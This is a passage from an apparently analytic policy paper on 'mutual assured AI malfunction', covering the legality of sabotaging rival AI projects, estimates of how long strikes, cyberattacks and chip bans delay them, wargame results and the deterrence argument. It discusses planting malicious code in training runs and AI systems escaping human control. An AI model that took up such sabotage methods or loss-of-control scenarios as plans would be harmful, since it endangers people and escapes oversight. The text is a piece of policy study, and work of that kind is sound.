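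By that standard, an attack on an unfinished AI project is almost always prevention, because the owner would still have to finish the model, use it to develop weapons, build them and decide to attack. Mazarr accordingly treats MAIM as a threat of preventive war, while Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption.

A looser definition of imminence would help Hendrycks and Khoja's argument. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, cited by Middle East Eye, explains that an attack can count as imminent in a causal sense if the attacker has the intent and capability to carry it out and there will be no later chance to stop it. A state that saw a rival begin an intelligence recursion could argue that six months later nobody would be able to stop the rival. But the rival would not yet have the capability to attack, and its intent might be unknown.

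Timing also makes MAIM harder to justify under the *Caroline* standard. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. But the more time rivals have, the harder it is for them to claim that they had no moment for deliberation, as the standard requires. A recursion that took days would fit the standard better, but rivals might not notice it soon enough to act.

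*A More Secure World*, the 2004 report of a United Nations high-level panel, considered the argument that some dangers are too great to wait for. It answered that a state with good evidence of such a danger should take it to the Security Council. If the Council refused to act, there would "by definition" be time for persuasion, deterrence and containment. That may not be true of AI, because the last chance to stop a project could come well before an attack was imminent. The panel's other objection to states acting alone is harder to answer: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." A rule that let the United States bomb a Chinese laboratory for what it might build would also let China bomb American laboratories, which are further ahead.

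Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, but the comparison weakens their legal case. Israel called the February 2026 strikes "preventive" (Asia Pacific Report, 2026), and Just Security described a broad consensus forming among international lawyers that the operation went beyond self-defense. Iran had also agreed by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, whereas no treaty bans superintelligence.

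The law could change if enough states accepted preventive force. The law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen saw some Western governments' mild or supportive reactions to the Iran strikes as a sign of dissatisfaction with the current rules. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* disputes their argument and calls the strikes a war of aggression.

### Classifying the milder measures

Lawyers call an act **unfriendly** if it harms another state's interests without breaking any obligation. Refusing to trade is the usual example. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that an American embargo did not violate the general rule against intervention but did violate the two countries' friendship treaty. Bans on selling chips or renting out computing power are therefore lawful unless they break a trade agreement, and many such agreements make exceptions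 for national security.

**Prohibited intervention** is coercion over something a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. It does not require force. Disabling a government's AI computers to make it abandon its program would probably qualify. Secretly spoiling a private company's training run is a harder case, partly because lawyers disagree about whether anyone can coerce a government that does not know what is happening.

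A **countermeasure** is an act that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. It must be proportionate, avoid force and end when the violation ends. A government worried about a rival's AI project will usually have no violation to respond to. The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that international law limits a state's weapons only through rules the state has accepted. If a state joined a treaty against superintelligence and then broke it, other members could justify nonviolent sabotage as a countermeasure, but not bombing.

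Spying fits none of these categories well. Nearly every country employs spies, though all punish foreign ones. The *Tallinn Manual*, a nonbinding study of cyber operations by international experts, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the methods a state uses may be. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking to give their own firms a commercial advantage. That promise was political, not legally binding, and a government that stole model weights could say it did so for national security.

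### When does a cyberattack count as force?

The *Tallinn Manual* judges a cyber operation by comparing its scale and effects with those of a physical one. It treats Stuxnet as a use of force because it damaged centrifuges, but reports disagreement among experts about whether it was also an armed attack. Only an armed attack gives the victim a right to use force in self-defense. The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, while the United States maintains that any unlawful use of force qualifies.

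The law is least settled on covert sabotage. If malware ruined a $1 billion training run but left every chip intact, it would not count as force under a definition that requires physical damage or injury. France, however, said in 2019 that a cyber operation without physical effects could still qualify. Governments also disagree about whether such an operation is unlawful when it is neither force nor intervention. France says it can violate a state's sovereignty, but Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that such an operation could break.

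| Measure | Likely legal category in peacetime | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | Lawful | Little |
| Agreed inspection | Lawful by consent | Whether inspectors stay within the agreement |
| Espionage | Not unlawful in itself | Whether the method violates sovereignty |
| Refusing chips and chipmaking machines | Unfriendly but lawful | Trade agreements |
| Limits built into chips and disclosed at sale | Lawful as a condition of sale | Later uses the buyer did not accept |
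| Refusing cloud computing and access to models | Unfriendly but lawful | Trade agreements |
| Theft of model weights | Usually treated as espionage | Promises not to steal for commercial gain |
| Covert sabotage of a training run | Violation of sovereignty or intervention | No agreement on effects without physical damage |
| Switching off sold chips without consent | Possibly intervention | Whether it is only a harsh form of export control |
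| Overt cyberattack on a data center or its power | Force if it causes serious physical damage | When force becomes an armed attack |
| Physical attack | Force, and usually an armed attack | Whether self-defense can excuse it |
| Broader hostilities | Armed attack | Who is defending and who is attacking |

Like Schelling's reasoning about thresholds, the law treats even a small use of force more severely than a very costly embargo.

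### Is a bid for dominance an act of war?

Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja called them self-defense. This dispute is partly legal. Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, because no rival could trust the winner not to use its power.

The Charter's test for self-defense is an armed attack, not an "act of war." Building a weapon is not an armed attack, even if the weapon would be decisive. The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 did not give the Soviet Union a legal right to bomb American laboratories. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticizes the law for concentrating on how wars start and are fought, with little coverage of military preparations in peacetime. Hendrycks and Khoja in effect ask states to fill part of that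 gap by treating one kind of preparation as an attack.

The case for using force would be strongest against a government that had announced it would use superintelligence to disarm its rivals and was visibly pursuing recursive AI self-improvement. Without such an announcement, states considering force would be inferring that government's intent from its capability.

RAND's objection is stronger as a complaint about who decides, because a coercive act can still be lawful. A member of the 2004 panel warned in *When is it right to fight* that under a doctrine of prevention the state using force remains the "sole judge" of whether the threat is real. With AI, that state would also be competing in the race and relying on poor intelligence about its rival's models.

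The Charter bans threats of force as well as force, which creates a further legal problem for MAIM. According to a Just Security analysis of American threats against Iran, a threat is unlawful if it is effectively communicated, it is credible and coercive, and the threatened force would have no legal basis. MAIM's proponents want the first two conditions met, and in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* they urge the United States to make clear that a destabilizing AI project will provoke retaliation. If a missile strike on such a project would be unlawful, so would a clear and credible threat to launch one. A threat of sabotage that fell short of force would not break this particular rule.

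### A project that is dangerous by accident

Suppose a laboratory wants to cure diseases and its government has no plans to dominate anyone, but the laboratory's AI might escape human control. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even allies would have reason for alarm, since a loss of control would threaten them too. That explains why a state might want to intervene, but it does not make the project an act of war. Self-defense is a response to an attack, and the laboratory is not planning one.

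The doctrine of necessity fits this case better. It can excuse an otherwise unlawful act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, in international waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast. Nobody was aboard and no government protested, whereas bombing a working data center would endanger its staff and draw a protest from the host government. Necessity also cannot excuse aggression, or an act that seriously damages an essential interest of the other state. It might cover a brief cyber operation that interrupted a runaway training run, but probably not an airstrike.

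RAND's objection also applies differently here, because stopping the project would still override the other government's decision but might save that government's own citizens. The attacker's motive then matters a great deal. The UN panel proposed five criteria for using force: a serious threat, a proper purpose, last resort, proportional means, and a reasonable chance of success without making things worse. A state that destroyed a rival's laboratory to prevent a loss of control, and then ran the same kind of experiment itself, would struggle to show a proper purpose.

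### Permission from the Security Council or a treaty

The Security Council can authorize force against any threat to international peace, including a distant one, so it would not have to prove that a project's owners meant harm. Its approval would remove the objection that the attack was unilateral. But *International Law and the Report of the High-Level U.N. Panel* (Kirgis, 2004) points out that each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, are both permanent members and could block action against themselves. The Council could still act against a project in a smaller country that no permanent member protects.

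Some opponents of superintelligence want a treaty to permit the use of force to stop its development. *Article XII* of one draft lets members take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, against anyone, including non-member states, if there is credible evidence that they are trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons, and a council of members reviews the action. The notes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describe narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed.

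Such a treaty would ban the activity among its members whatever the developer intended, so the accidental case would no longer be a problem. Each member would also have accepted the possibility of attack. Lawyers might still argue about whether a government can consent in advance to a bombing that it opposes when it happens, and the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties.

A state that did not sign would not have consented to the draft's terms. The draft relies on the right of self-defense and asserts that it may require "pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same disputed claim. Support from more governments would make an attack less unilateral and could influence how the law develops, but their signatures alone cannot remove a non-signatory's protection under the Charter.

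### When is a data center a lawful target?

Separate rules govern how states fight, and they bind an aggressor and its victim equally. They apply as soon as one state begins hostilities against another, so even a single missile strike on a data center in peacetime would have to comply with them.

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that an attacker may target an object only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage. A data center that processes battlefield intelligence easily meets this test, but one that only stores park rangers' personnel files does not, even if the rangers work for an army agency. The particular site has to serve the military or be almost certain to do so, so a contract between its owner and the military is not enough.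 Having once trained a military model that now runs elsewhere is not enough either.

The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt about whether an object is civilian must presume that it is. Iranian media said the March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers were meant to identify the sites' military role, but Iran had to establish that role before attacking. No public evidence shows that the sites did military work. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that a data center supporting AI-enabled targeting could be a military objective, but finds that the record does not establish this for the Amazon sites. The arms researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian and therefore unlawful targets.

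Many data centers serve both military and civilian users. According to a lawyer quoted in The Intercept (2026), the dominant view is that military use can make the entire building a target. An attack must still be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians and civilian property must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

Suppose an army uses 500 of the 10,000 servers in one building, and hospitals and banks use the rest. Just Security explains that the United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single military objective, so the attacker would not have to count the other 9,500 servers as civilian damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker would have to count them. On either view, the attacker must count likely deaths among staff and neighbors, as well as foreseeable deaths among patients whose hospitals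 lose their records. Customers' trouble reaching their bank accounts would not count unless it led to something worse, such as severe hunger.

If the army has copies of its data elsewhere and can switch to them within an hour, destroying the building brings little military advantage, so the same civilian harm is more likely to be excessive. In the Red Cross's view, an attacker that could cut off the army's 500 servers with a cyber operation would also have to consider doing that instead.

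The defending side must also take feasible steps to keep military work away from civilians, for example by using separate buildings, as South Korea does with its defense data center. AI companies that serve soldiers and the public from the same chips make this harder.

These rules create another obstacle to bombing a project whose only danger is an accident. If a private laboratory has no military customers and its model has no planned military use, its data center contributes nothing to military action. The data center is then a civilian object, and an attacker may not target it, however dangerous the model is.

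## Which measures would halt a determined project

How long a measure delays a determined project depends mostly on what the project has left to rebuild with. It needs staff, their knowledge and files, model weights, chips, and a way to get more chips. No measure short of a large war removes all of these, and most affect only one or two.

A project's staff and knowledge would survive almost any measure taken against it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) ranks the attacks a frightened government might consider, and puts repeated assassinations of leading researchers between covert sabotage and missile strikes. Even these assassinations would leave behind the code, the surviving colleagues and the AI models that already write most of the leading laboratories' software.

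A model's weights are lost only if every copy is destroyed. However, Delaney points out that an attacker could plant malicious code in a training run, or merely claim to have done so, and the owner might then distrust the model and hesitate to use it for military work.

A rival's existing chips and its supply of new ones are easier to attack, but a single measure usually affects only one of them. Bombing a data center destroys chips but doesn't stop factories from making more. An export ban stops new deliveries, but the rival keeps the chips it already has.

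Iran's nuclear program is the closest real case of a determined project under attack. American and Israeli efforts to destroy its facilities and force Tehran to negotiate the program away had not succeeded by November 2026, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because enriched uranium keeps its value for decades, while a year's delay may leave an AI project with outdated chips and models. But an AI project can keep perfect copies of its models, its most valuable product, in several countries, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

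The table makes this comparison for a determined, government-backed project. The times are rough judgments, except those for strikes on data centers, which are calculated below.

| Measure | What the project keeps | Likely effect | Time bought | Target's best answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and inspection | Everything | None alone | None | Hide sites, mislead observers | Good on large sites, poor on what the chips are doing |
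| Ban on finished chips | Staff, knowledge, weights, existing chips, its own factories | Slower growth | Probably months so far | Smuggle, rent abroad, make chips at home | Fair: four years of use against China, but nothing to compare them with |
| Ban on chipmaking machines and servicing | Staff, knowledge, weights, existing chips | Slower growth, after a lag | Possibly years | Stockpile parts, develop its own machines | Fair: China still lacks advanced lithography |
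| Limits built into chips, including remote shutdown | Everything except free use of those chips | Little, if it has enough unrestricted chips | Unknown | Refuse the chips or unlock them | Poor: nobody has built a robust off-switch |
| Refusing cloud computing | Staff, knowledge, saved weights, its own chips | Rented work stops at once | Little, if it owns enough chips | Move work home, rent through front companies | Poor: the main American rule dates from November 2026 |
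| Refusing access to models | Everything it owns | Slightly slower development | Probably short | Use resellers and open weights | Fair, but mostly from the companies refusing access |
| Theft of weights | Everything | It may lose its lead but can carry on | None | Tighten security | Mostly expert judgment |
| Covert sabotage | Staff, knowledge, checkpoints, most chips | Slower progress | Days to months | Find the cause, return to a checkpoint | Poor: one insider case, older malware and games |
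| Overt cyberattack | Staff, knowledge, backups, most chips | Interruption | Days, or months if equipment breaks | Keep backups, spare parts and other sites | Poor: no known case against a frontier project |
| Strikes on data centers and power | Staff, knowledge, backups, chip supply | Interruption, or a halt if the attacker can keep hitting new sites | About 1 to 9 months if chips keep arriving, longer if not | Disperse, bury, take over other sites | Fair on damage, none on frontier projects |
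| Strikes on chip factories | Staff, knowledge, weights, existing chips | Growth stops, with no immediate loss | Possibly years | Stockpile chips beforehand | None, beyond how long factories take to build |
| Broader hostilities | Uncertain | Possibly a halt | Possibly years | Retaliate | None |
| Early limits on chip supply and large sites, with inspection | Staff, knowledge, existing weights | A halt, if the limits are low enough | As long as states keep them up | Use secret sites, homemade chips and better algorithms | Untested |

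### How long it takes to replace lost chips

Suppose a project's compute doubles every T months, and an attack destroys a fraction f of it. If what remains goes on doubling at the same rate, the project gets back to its old level after

delay in months = T × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f)).

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to make up the loss. A project that loses half its compute needs one doubling, and one that loses three-quarters needs two. The doubling time, T, is nine months if the project's compute grows as fast as Epoch AI estimates worldwide AI chip sales are growing. At that rate, losing 11%, the share of the available centrifuges that Stuxnet probably affected, would delay the project by about 1.5 months. Losing half would delay it by nine months, and losing 90% by about 30.

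The formula assumes that deliveries of new chips shrink in proportion to the loss. That could happen to a company that pays for new chips by renting out its old ones. But chips come from factories, and a government-backed project whose suppliers are unharmed could receive every chip it had already ordered and install them in data centers it was already building. In that case the project regains its old level after T × log₂(1 + f) months, which is much sooner after a heavy loss:

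| Share of compute destroyed | Months to recover if deliveries shrink in proportion | Months to recover if deliveries continue as planned |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 9 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 30 | 8.3 |
| 100% | Never | 9 |

If chip deliveries continued, even a project that lost every chip would regain its pre-attack compute in nine months. A project that lost 90% of its compute would be less than six months behind its original schedule after one year, and about two months behind after two years. A single wave of strikes therefore delays a project less than the damage would suggest, unless the attacker also hits the new sites or cuts off the chip supply.

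If an embargo cuts off all new chips, a project that loses half its chips has to work with the other half until the embargo ends or its own country can make replacements.

Better algorithms shorten the delay, because a project that needs less compute for the same result can make up a loss without replacing the chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient every nine months while compute also doubles every nine months, useful compute doubles every 4.5 months. The first column of delays then halves, so losing 90% delays the project by 15 months instead of 30. The nine months for algorithms is only an illustration, and a damaged project might improve its algorithms more slowly, because its researchers need chips for experiments. Better algorithms also matter less to a government that fears domination, because if both sides' algorithms improve equally, a side that lost half its chips still has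 half its former strength relative to the other.

The formula also gives the share of compute an attacker would have to destroy. Delaney counts a Chinese campaign against American AI as effective if it delays development by at least six months. If T is nine months and deliveries shrink in proportion, China would have to destroy 37% of American compute, or at least ten sites the size of Colossus 2. If deliveries continued, the figure would be 59%.

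### Spreading a training run over many sites

An attacker who can destroy five sites can wipe out a project that has only five. If the project divides its compute equally among 50 sites, the same attack destroys 10% of that compute and delays the project by about six weeks.

Dividing a training run between sites is difficult because chips training one model normally share their changes to the weights after every step. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, each step takes 10 seconds, and sending a full set of changes between two sites takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit connection. If the sites exchanged changes after every step, their chips would be idle about 94% of the time. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. Exchanging changes every 500 steps would reduce the idle time to about 3%. But the copies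 become more different between exchanges, so the run may need more total computing to produce an equally good model.

In 2026 developers used such a method to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, over the internet. The model is small by frontier standards, and nobody has publicly shown that a frontier training run works well over dozens of distant sites. The later stages of training are easier to divide across sites, and so is the work of running AI systems that do research.

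Delaney treats distributed training and underground data centers as the two main ways a project could continue under attack. He notes that compute is now very centralized and fairly easy to destroy, and that protecting it would take time and money, which could let a rival catch up. The threat of an attack can therefore slow a project even if no attack comes. Spreading training across several sites also creates weak points, such as the cables between them, though a site that loses its connection can keep training its own copy of the model for a while.

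A large enough attack could work even against a dispersed project. The most extreme option on Delaney's list is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics across the United States. Delaney thinks this would set AI development back by years, but it would also be an act of nuclear war against the whole population.

### Why lost compute is not lost capability

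A project that loses half its compute loses less than half its ability to improve its models. The United States and China show how loosely compute and capability are connected. According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. By the formula above, a ninefold gap equals about 28 months of growth, but China's best released models are only about three to eight months behind.

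Compute may become more important. Parrack argues that as AI takes over research, a country with more chips will be able to run more AI researchers and experiments at once. An attack that destroyed those chips would then also reduce the number of AI researchers the country could run.

Estimates of the effect of a voluntary slowdown help show which uses of compute matter most. Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining (the initial training on text) by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modeling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues.

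Delaying the use of new models in research has more effect. Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if it did this with every model while AI research was being automated, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The delay isn't longer, they explain, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

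A lasting cut in research compute causes the longest delay of these options. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share of compute AI companies devote to improving their models, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example of a company without a cap, that share is 64%. Cutting it to 15% would remove about 19 months of growth in research compute, so a loss of that size would delay the explosion by about 12 months. This comparison is rough because the 64% is only an illustration.

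All these figures come from one forecasting group or its model, so they do not confirm one another. They are also estimates for companies slowing down voluntarily. A missile strike on a laboratory's main site would delay the laboratory by more than two or three days, because it would lose the chips it uses for experiments as well as those for pretraining. But sabotage that ruined only one pretraining run would be much like Anthropic's delay. The attacker could destroy six weeks of expensive work and hardly change when the rival reached a dangerous capability.

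### What happened in the games

Players in tabletop exercises have tried many of these measures against each other. In the games that David Abecassis of MIRI had seen, sabotage slowed both sides, but no form of attack halted AI development.

The largest published set of games had similar results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of "Intelligence Rising" between 2020 and 2024. Teams played the American and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Alphabet and Tencent, racing toward AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Interrupting the supply of chips slowed progress but didn't stop it. In a typical case, China blockaded Taiwan's chip exports, the American companies slowed down, and the American response made the world less stable.

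Attacks often came late, and in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Hacking was often decisive at that stage, most commonly because it let one side steal the other's research. Military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centers, but the players also lost AI researchers and safety work, and whoever still had a working project had a strong reason to use it quickly. A strike with this effect could be worse than no strike for a government that fears losing control of AI.

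These games are weak evidence about what sabotage can do. The lessons of "Intelligence Rising" come from structured interviews with its three lead facilitators. Dice decided many of the outcomes. When players cut off a rival's chips, the facilitators judged how much the rival's research capacity fell, so the finding that AI slowed but did not stop may partly reflect their expectations. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense website, reviewed wargames presented as analytic and found that most had not included enough control games or properly allowed for bias and chance.

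A small number of games is also weak evidence about rare events. If sabotage had a one in five chance of halting a project in each game, a set of ten games would still include no halts about 11% of the time.

The games are somewhat better evidence about behavior. Players given a large stake in winning usually kept going after an attack, and losing players often lashed out. Real leaders would have far more to lose, which could make them more cautious or more desperate.

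### Limiting compute before the dangerous project exists

Combining measures and applying them early gives the best chance of a halt. Suppose a project has two million H100-equivalents. If a strike destroys half of them and deliveries continue, the project recovers in about five months. If a ban stops deliveries but nobody attacks, the project keeps all two million. With both measures, it has one million until the ban ends or it can make its own chips.

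Limiting chips early keeps the rival's stock small. If that stock doubles every nine months, a complete ban imposed two years from now would leave the rival with more than six times as many chips as a ban imposed today. An early limit can also take effect before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Once the model's weights exist, the owner can hide copies, and needs far fewer chips to run the model than to train it.

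MIRI argues for acting on chip production and large data centers partly because a government that waits until a rival is running fully automated AI research is reacting about as late as it can. Models also improve at many tasks at once, so a laboratory aiming only for a better programming assistant might build a system that could do AI research before outsiders noticed.

Even the severe combination above might not halt a project. One million H100-equivalents is about as much as Colossus 2 has, which is plenty for a frontier training run. States have to keep the project's compute below what a dangerous system requires, but nobody knows how much that is, and the requirement falls as algorithms improve. If it halves every nine months, a limit set at an eighth of today's requirement stops working after 27 months.

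States would therefore have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict both dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training. Verification is central to the plan because the members would not trust each other.

The burden on the public depends on how broad the limits are. Freezing the world's stock of AI chips for two years would be fairly simple to check at the factories, but it would leave everyone with about 16% of the compute they would otherwise have had. Hospitals and small companies would lose compute along with the frontier laboratories. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current, safe uses of AI. This would burden the public much less but be harder to enforce, because the same chips can be used to serve customers or do research.

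Larsen and Dean suggest a way to check whether companies are obeying their cap on the chips used for research. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and let an independent auditor verify the totals. It could use the freed chips to serve customers. But the auditors would have to see inside the laboratories, and a company could move its chips back to research as soon as the checks stopped. Larsen and Dean hope to gain a year this way. They do not expect that to be long enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

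The United States could not impose the full combination on China by export controls alone. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents this year. Controls on memory and chipmaking machines can reduce that number, but ending production would require China's consent or an attack on factories in mainland China. China is very unlikely to accept limits that apply only to itself, so the United States would have to restrict its own laboratories, which lead the field, to get that consent.

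## The case for mutual assured AI malfunction, premise by premise

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for preventing a race to superintelligence by keeping every large AI project vulnerable to sabotage. In Hendrycks and colleagues' description, a state that seeks an AI monopoly has to assume that its rivals will disable the project before it nears completion, so it has little reason to try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

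The threat would apply to bids for dominance, above all an intelligence recursion, but not to ordinary AI development. In its simplest form MAIM needs no treaty, because each state can prepare to sabotage its rivals on its own. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that version to be less stable, and want states to add to it. Both sides would know the ladder of escalation in advance and leave their largest data centers unfortified. They would discuss which activities they find intolerable, give each other some view of their projects, and eventually allow inspections, partly carried out by AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would get the world through some dangerous years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

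Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper never makes clear whether MAIM describes how states will behave or recommends how they should. A defender of the proposal conceded the point in the comments under their article and separated the two. In the defender's account, MAIM describes frontier projects as vulnerable today and rivals as having a motive to attack them. It recommends that states keep the projects vulnerable as technology changes, for example by agreeing to concentrate their chips in a few large sites even when they no longer need to.

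MAIM is so far only partly accurate as a description. Frontier projects are vulnerable, but governments do not seem to expect the sabotage that is supposed to restrain them. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still treated the United States as lacking a national AI deterrence strategy.

The argument for MAIM has five premises:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate or endanger all the others.
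2. Its rivals would see it coming.
3. They could disable the project.
4. They would be willing to.
5. The builder, expecting all this, would hold back.

### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear weapons?

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that superintelligence could free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation by finding an enemy's hidden missiles or shooting them down in flight. The political scientist James Fearon thinks this very unlikely. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) starts from Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 2% of China's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon sees no reason why an enemy made richer by AI would find it easier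 to invade.

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to build a nearly perfect defense or destroy almost every enemy weapon at once, including those on submarines, trucks and bombers and in hidden stockpiles. Suppose the enemy has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Even with a 99.9% chance for each weapon, there would be an 18% chance that at least one survived. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the operation, so it would have little idea of its true chances.

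That calculation assumes that each weapon survives or fails independently. A cyberattack on a shared command system might disable them all at once. Fearon replies that countries already keep these systems largely disconnected from outside networks and could isolate them more thoroughly. The outage would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

Defense looks even harder. Missiles can change course at random and release decoys. A country that lost faith in its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory, as traffickers do with drugs. If AI made it possible to track submarines throughout the oceans, Russia could move its missile submarines to Lake Baikal, out of reach of foreign navies.

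Most of these countermeasures take time, and Fearon accepts that rushing to restore a nuclear deterrent would create new dangers. A very fast recursion might give the leader an advantage before its rivals had adapted. But the leader would face delays too, because even a brilliantly designed weapon has to be manufactured and troops have to be trained to use it. Fearon concedes he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds on a large scale. He also takes no position on AI systems that pursue their own goals, so his argument addresses the fear of domination but not the fear of losing control.

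Other critics doubt that anyone will get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI improving through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Rivals could also stay close by stealing the leader's models.

MAIM's defender in the comments replies that a small gap in time can become a large gap in ability once progress accelerates, which makes a recursion a bid for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that rapid, incautious development also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country dominates. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it does little to reassure other countries, which would be in danger whether the leader kept control or lost it.

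Leaders may act on the fear of domination even if Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe AI can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unfounded worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

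Beijing shows some sign of worry. Gunitsky (2026) reports in *We're all going to die?* that China's minister of state security wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But a government can fear AI-assisted hacking without believing that superintelligence would end its independence, and only that belief would justify the risks of attacking an American project.

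### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and judge that MAIM lacks four and may lack the other three. The replies in the table come from Hendrycks and Khoja and from the comments under the original article.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | Lacking: AI advances gradually | A recursion is a usable line, and talks can refine it |
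| Visible threat | Incoming missiles can be seen in time | Lacking: projects may be hidden, or their abilities misjudged | Frontier projects are still few and poorly secured |
| Known attacker | The victim knows whom to strike back at | Lacking: AI can imitate another country's hackers | The risk of sabotage deters whoever is behind it |
| Retaliatory force survives | Very likely | Uncertain | MAIM does not rely on retaliation |
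| Response succeeds | Very likely | Uncertain: projects can move or rebuild | Delay and added cost are useful too |
| Weapons stay under control | Very likely | Uncertain: AI may escape | That gives even allies a reason to object |
| Both sides understand the situation | Yes | Lacking | Governments will learn as the danger becomes clearer |

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of these objections miss the point because MAIM relies on preemption, not retaliation. This answers the objection about retaliation well and the one about attribution fairly well. But the objections about red lines, visibility, success and mutual understanding remain, because the saboteur still needs to recognize the right project and be able to disable it, and the builder still needs to know that this is likely.

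A game-theory paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), explains why a threat of retaliation would come too late. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth attempting only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

where I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, the prize must be worth more than about 122. If the chance is only 10%, the prize must be worth more than 9,100. Secure retaliatory forces therefore make even a very large prize not worth the risk.

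The paper's model of an AI race has no equivalent of the destruction in mutual assured destruction. If the winner controls its AI, it dominates the loser, which has no way to strike back. If the winner loses control, the loser shares the disaster whether or not it raced. Waiting therefore makes neither side safer, and each is tempted to go first.

This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that rivals have to act before the project is complete. But it also assumes that AI would neutralize the loser's nuclear weapons, which Fearon denies. If he is right, a country that lost the race could still retaliate against an attempt to conquer it. Winning would then be worth less, and rivals would have less to gain from sabotaging a country that was about to win.

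### Seeing a recursion in time

MIRI's David Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawn partly from earlier work by Mazarr:

1. The rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It credibly has the means to respond.
5. It credibly has the will.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
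7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

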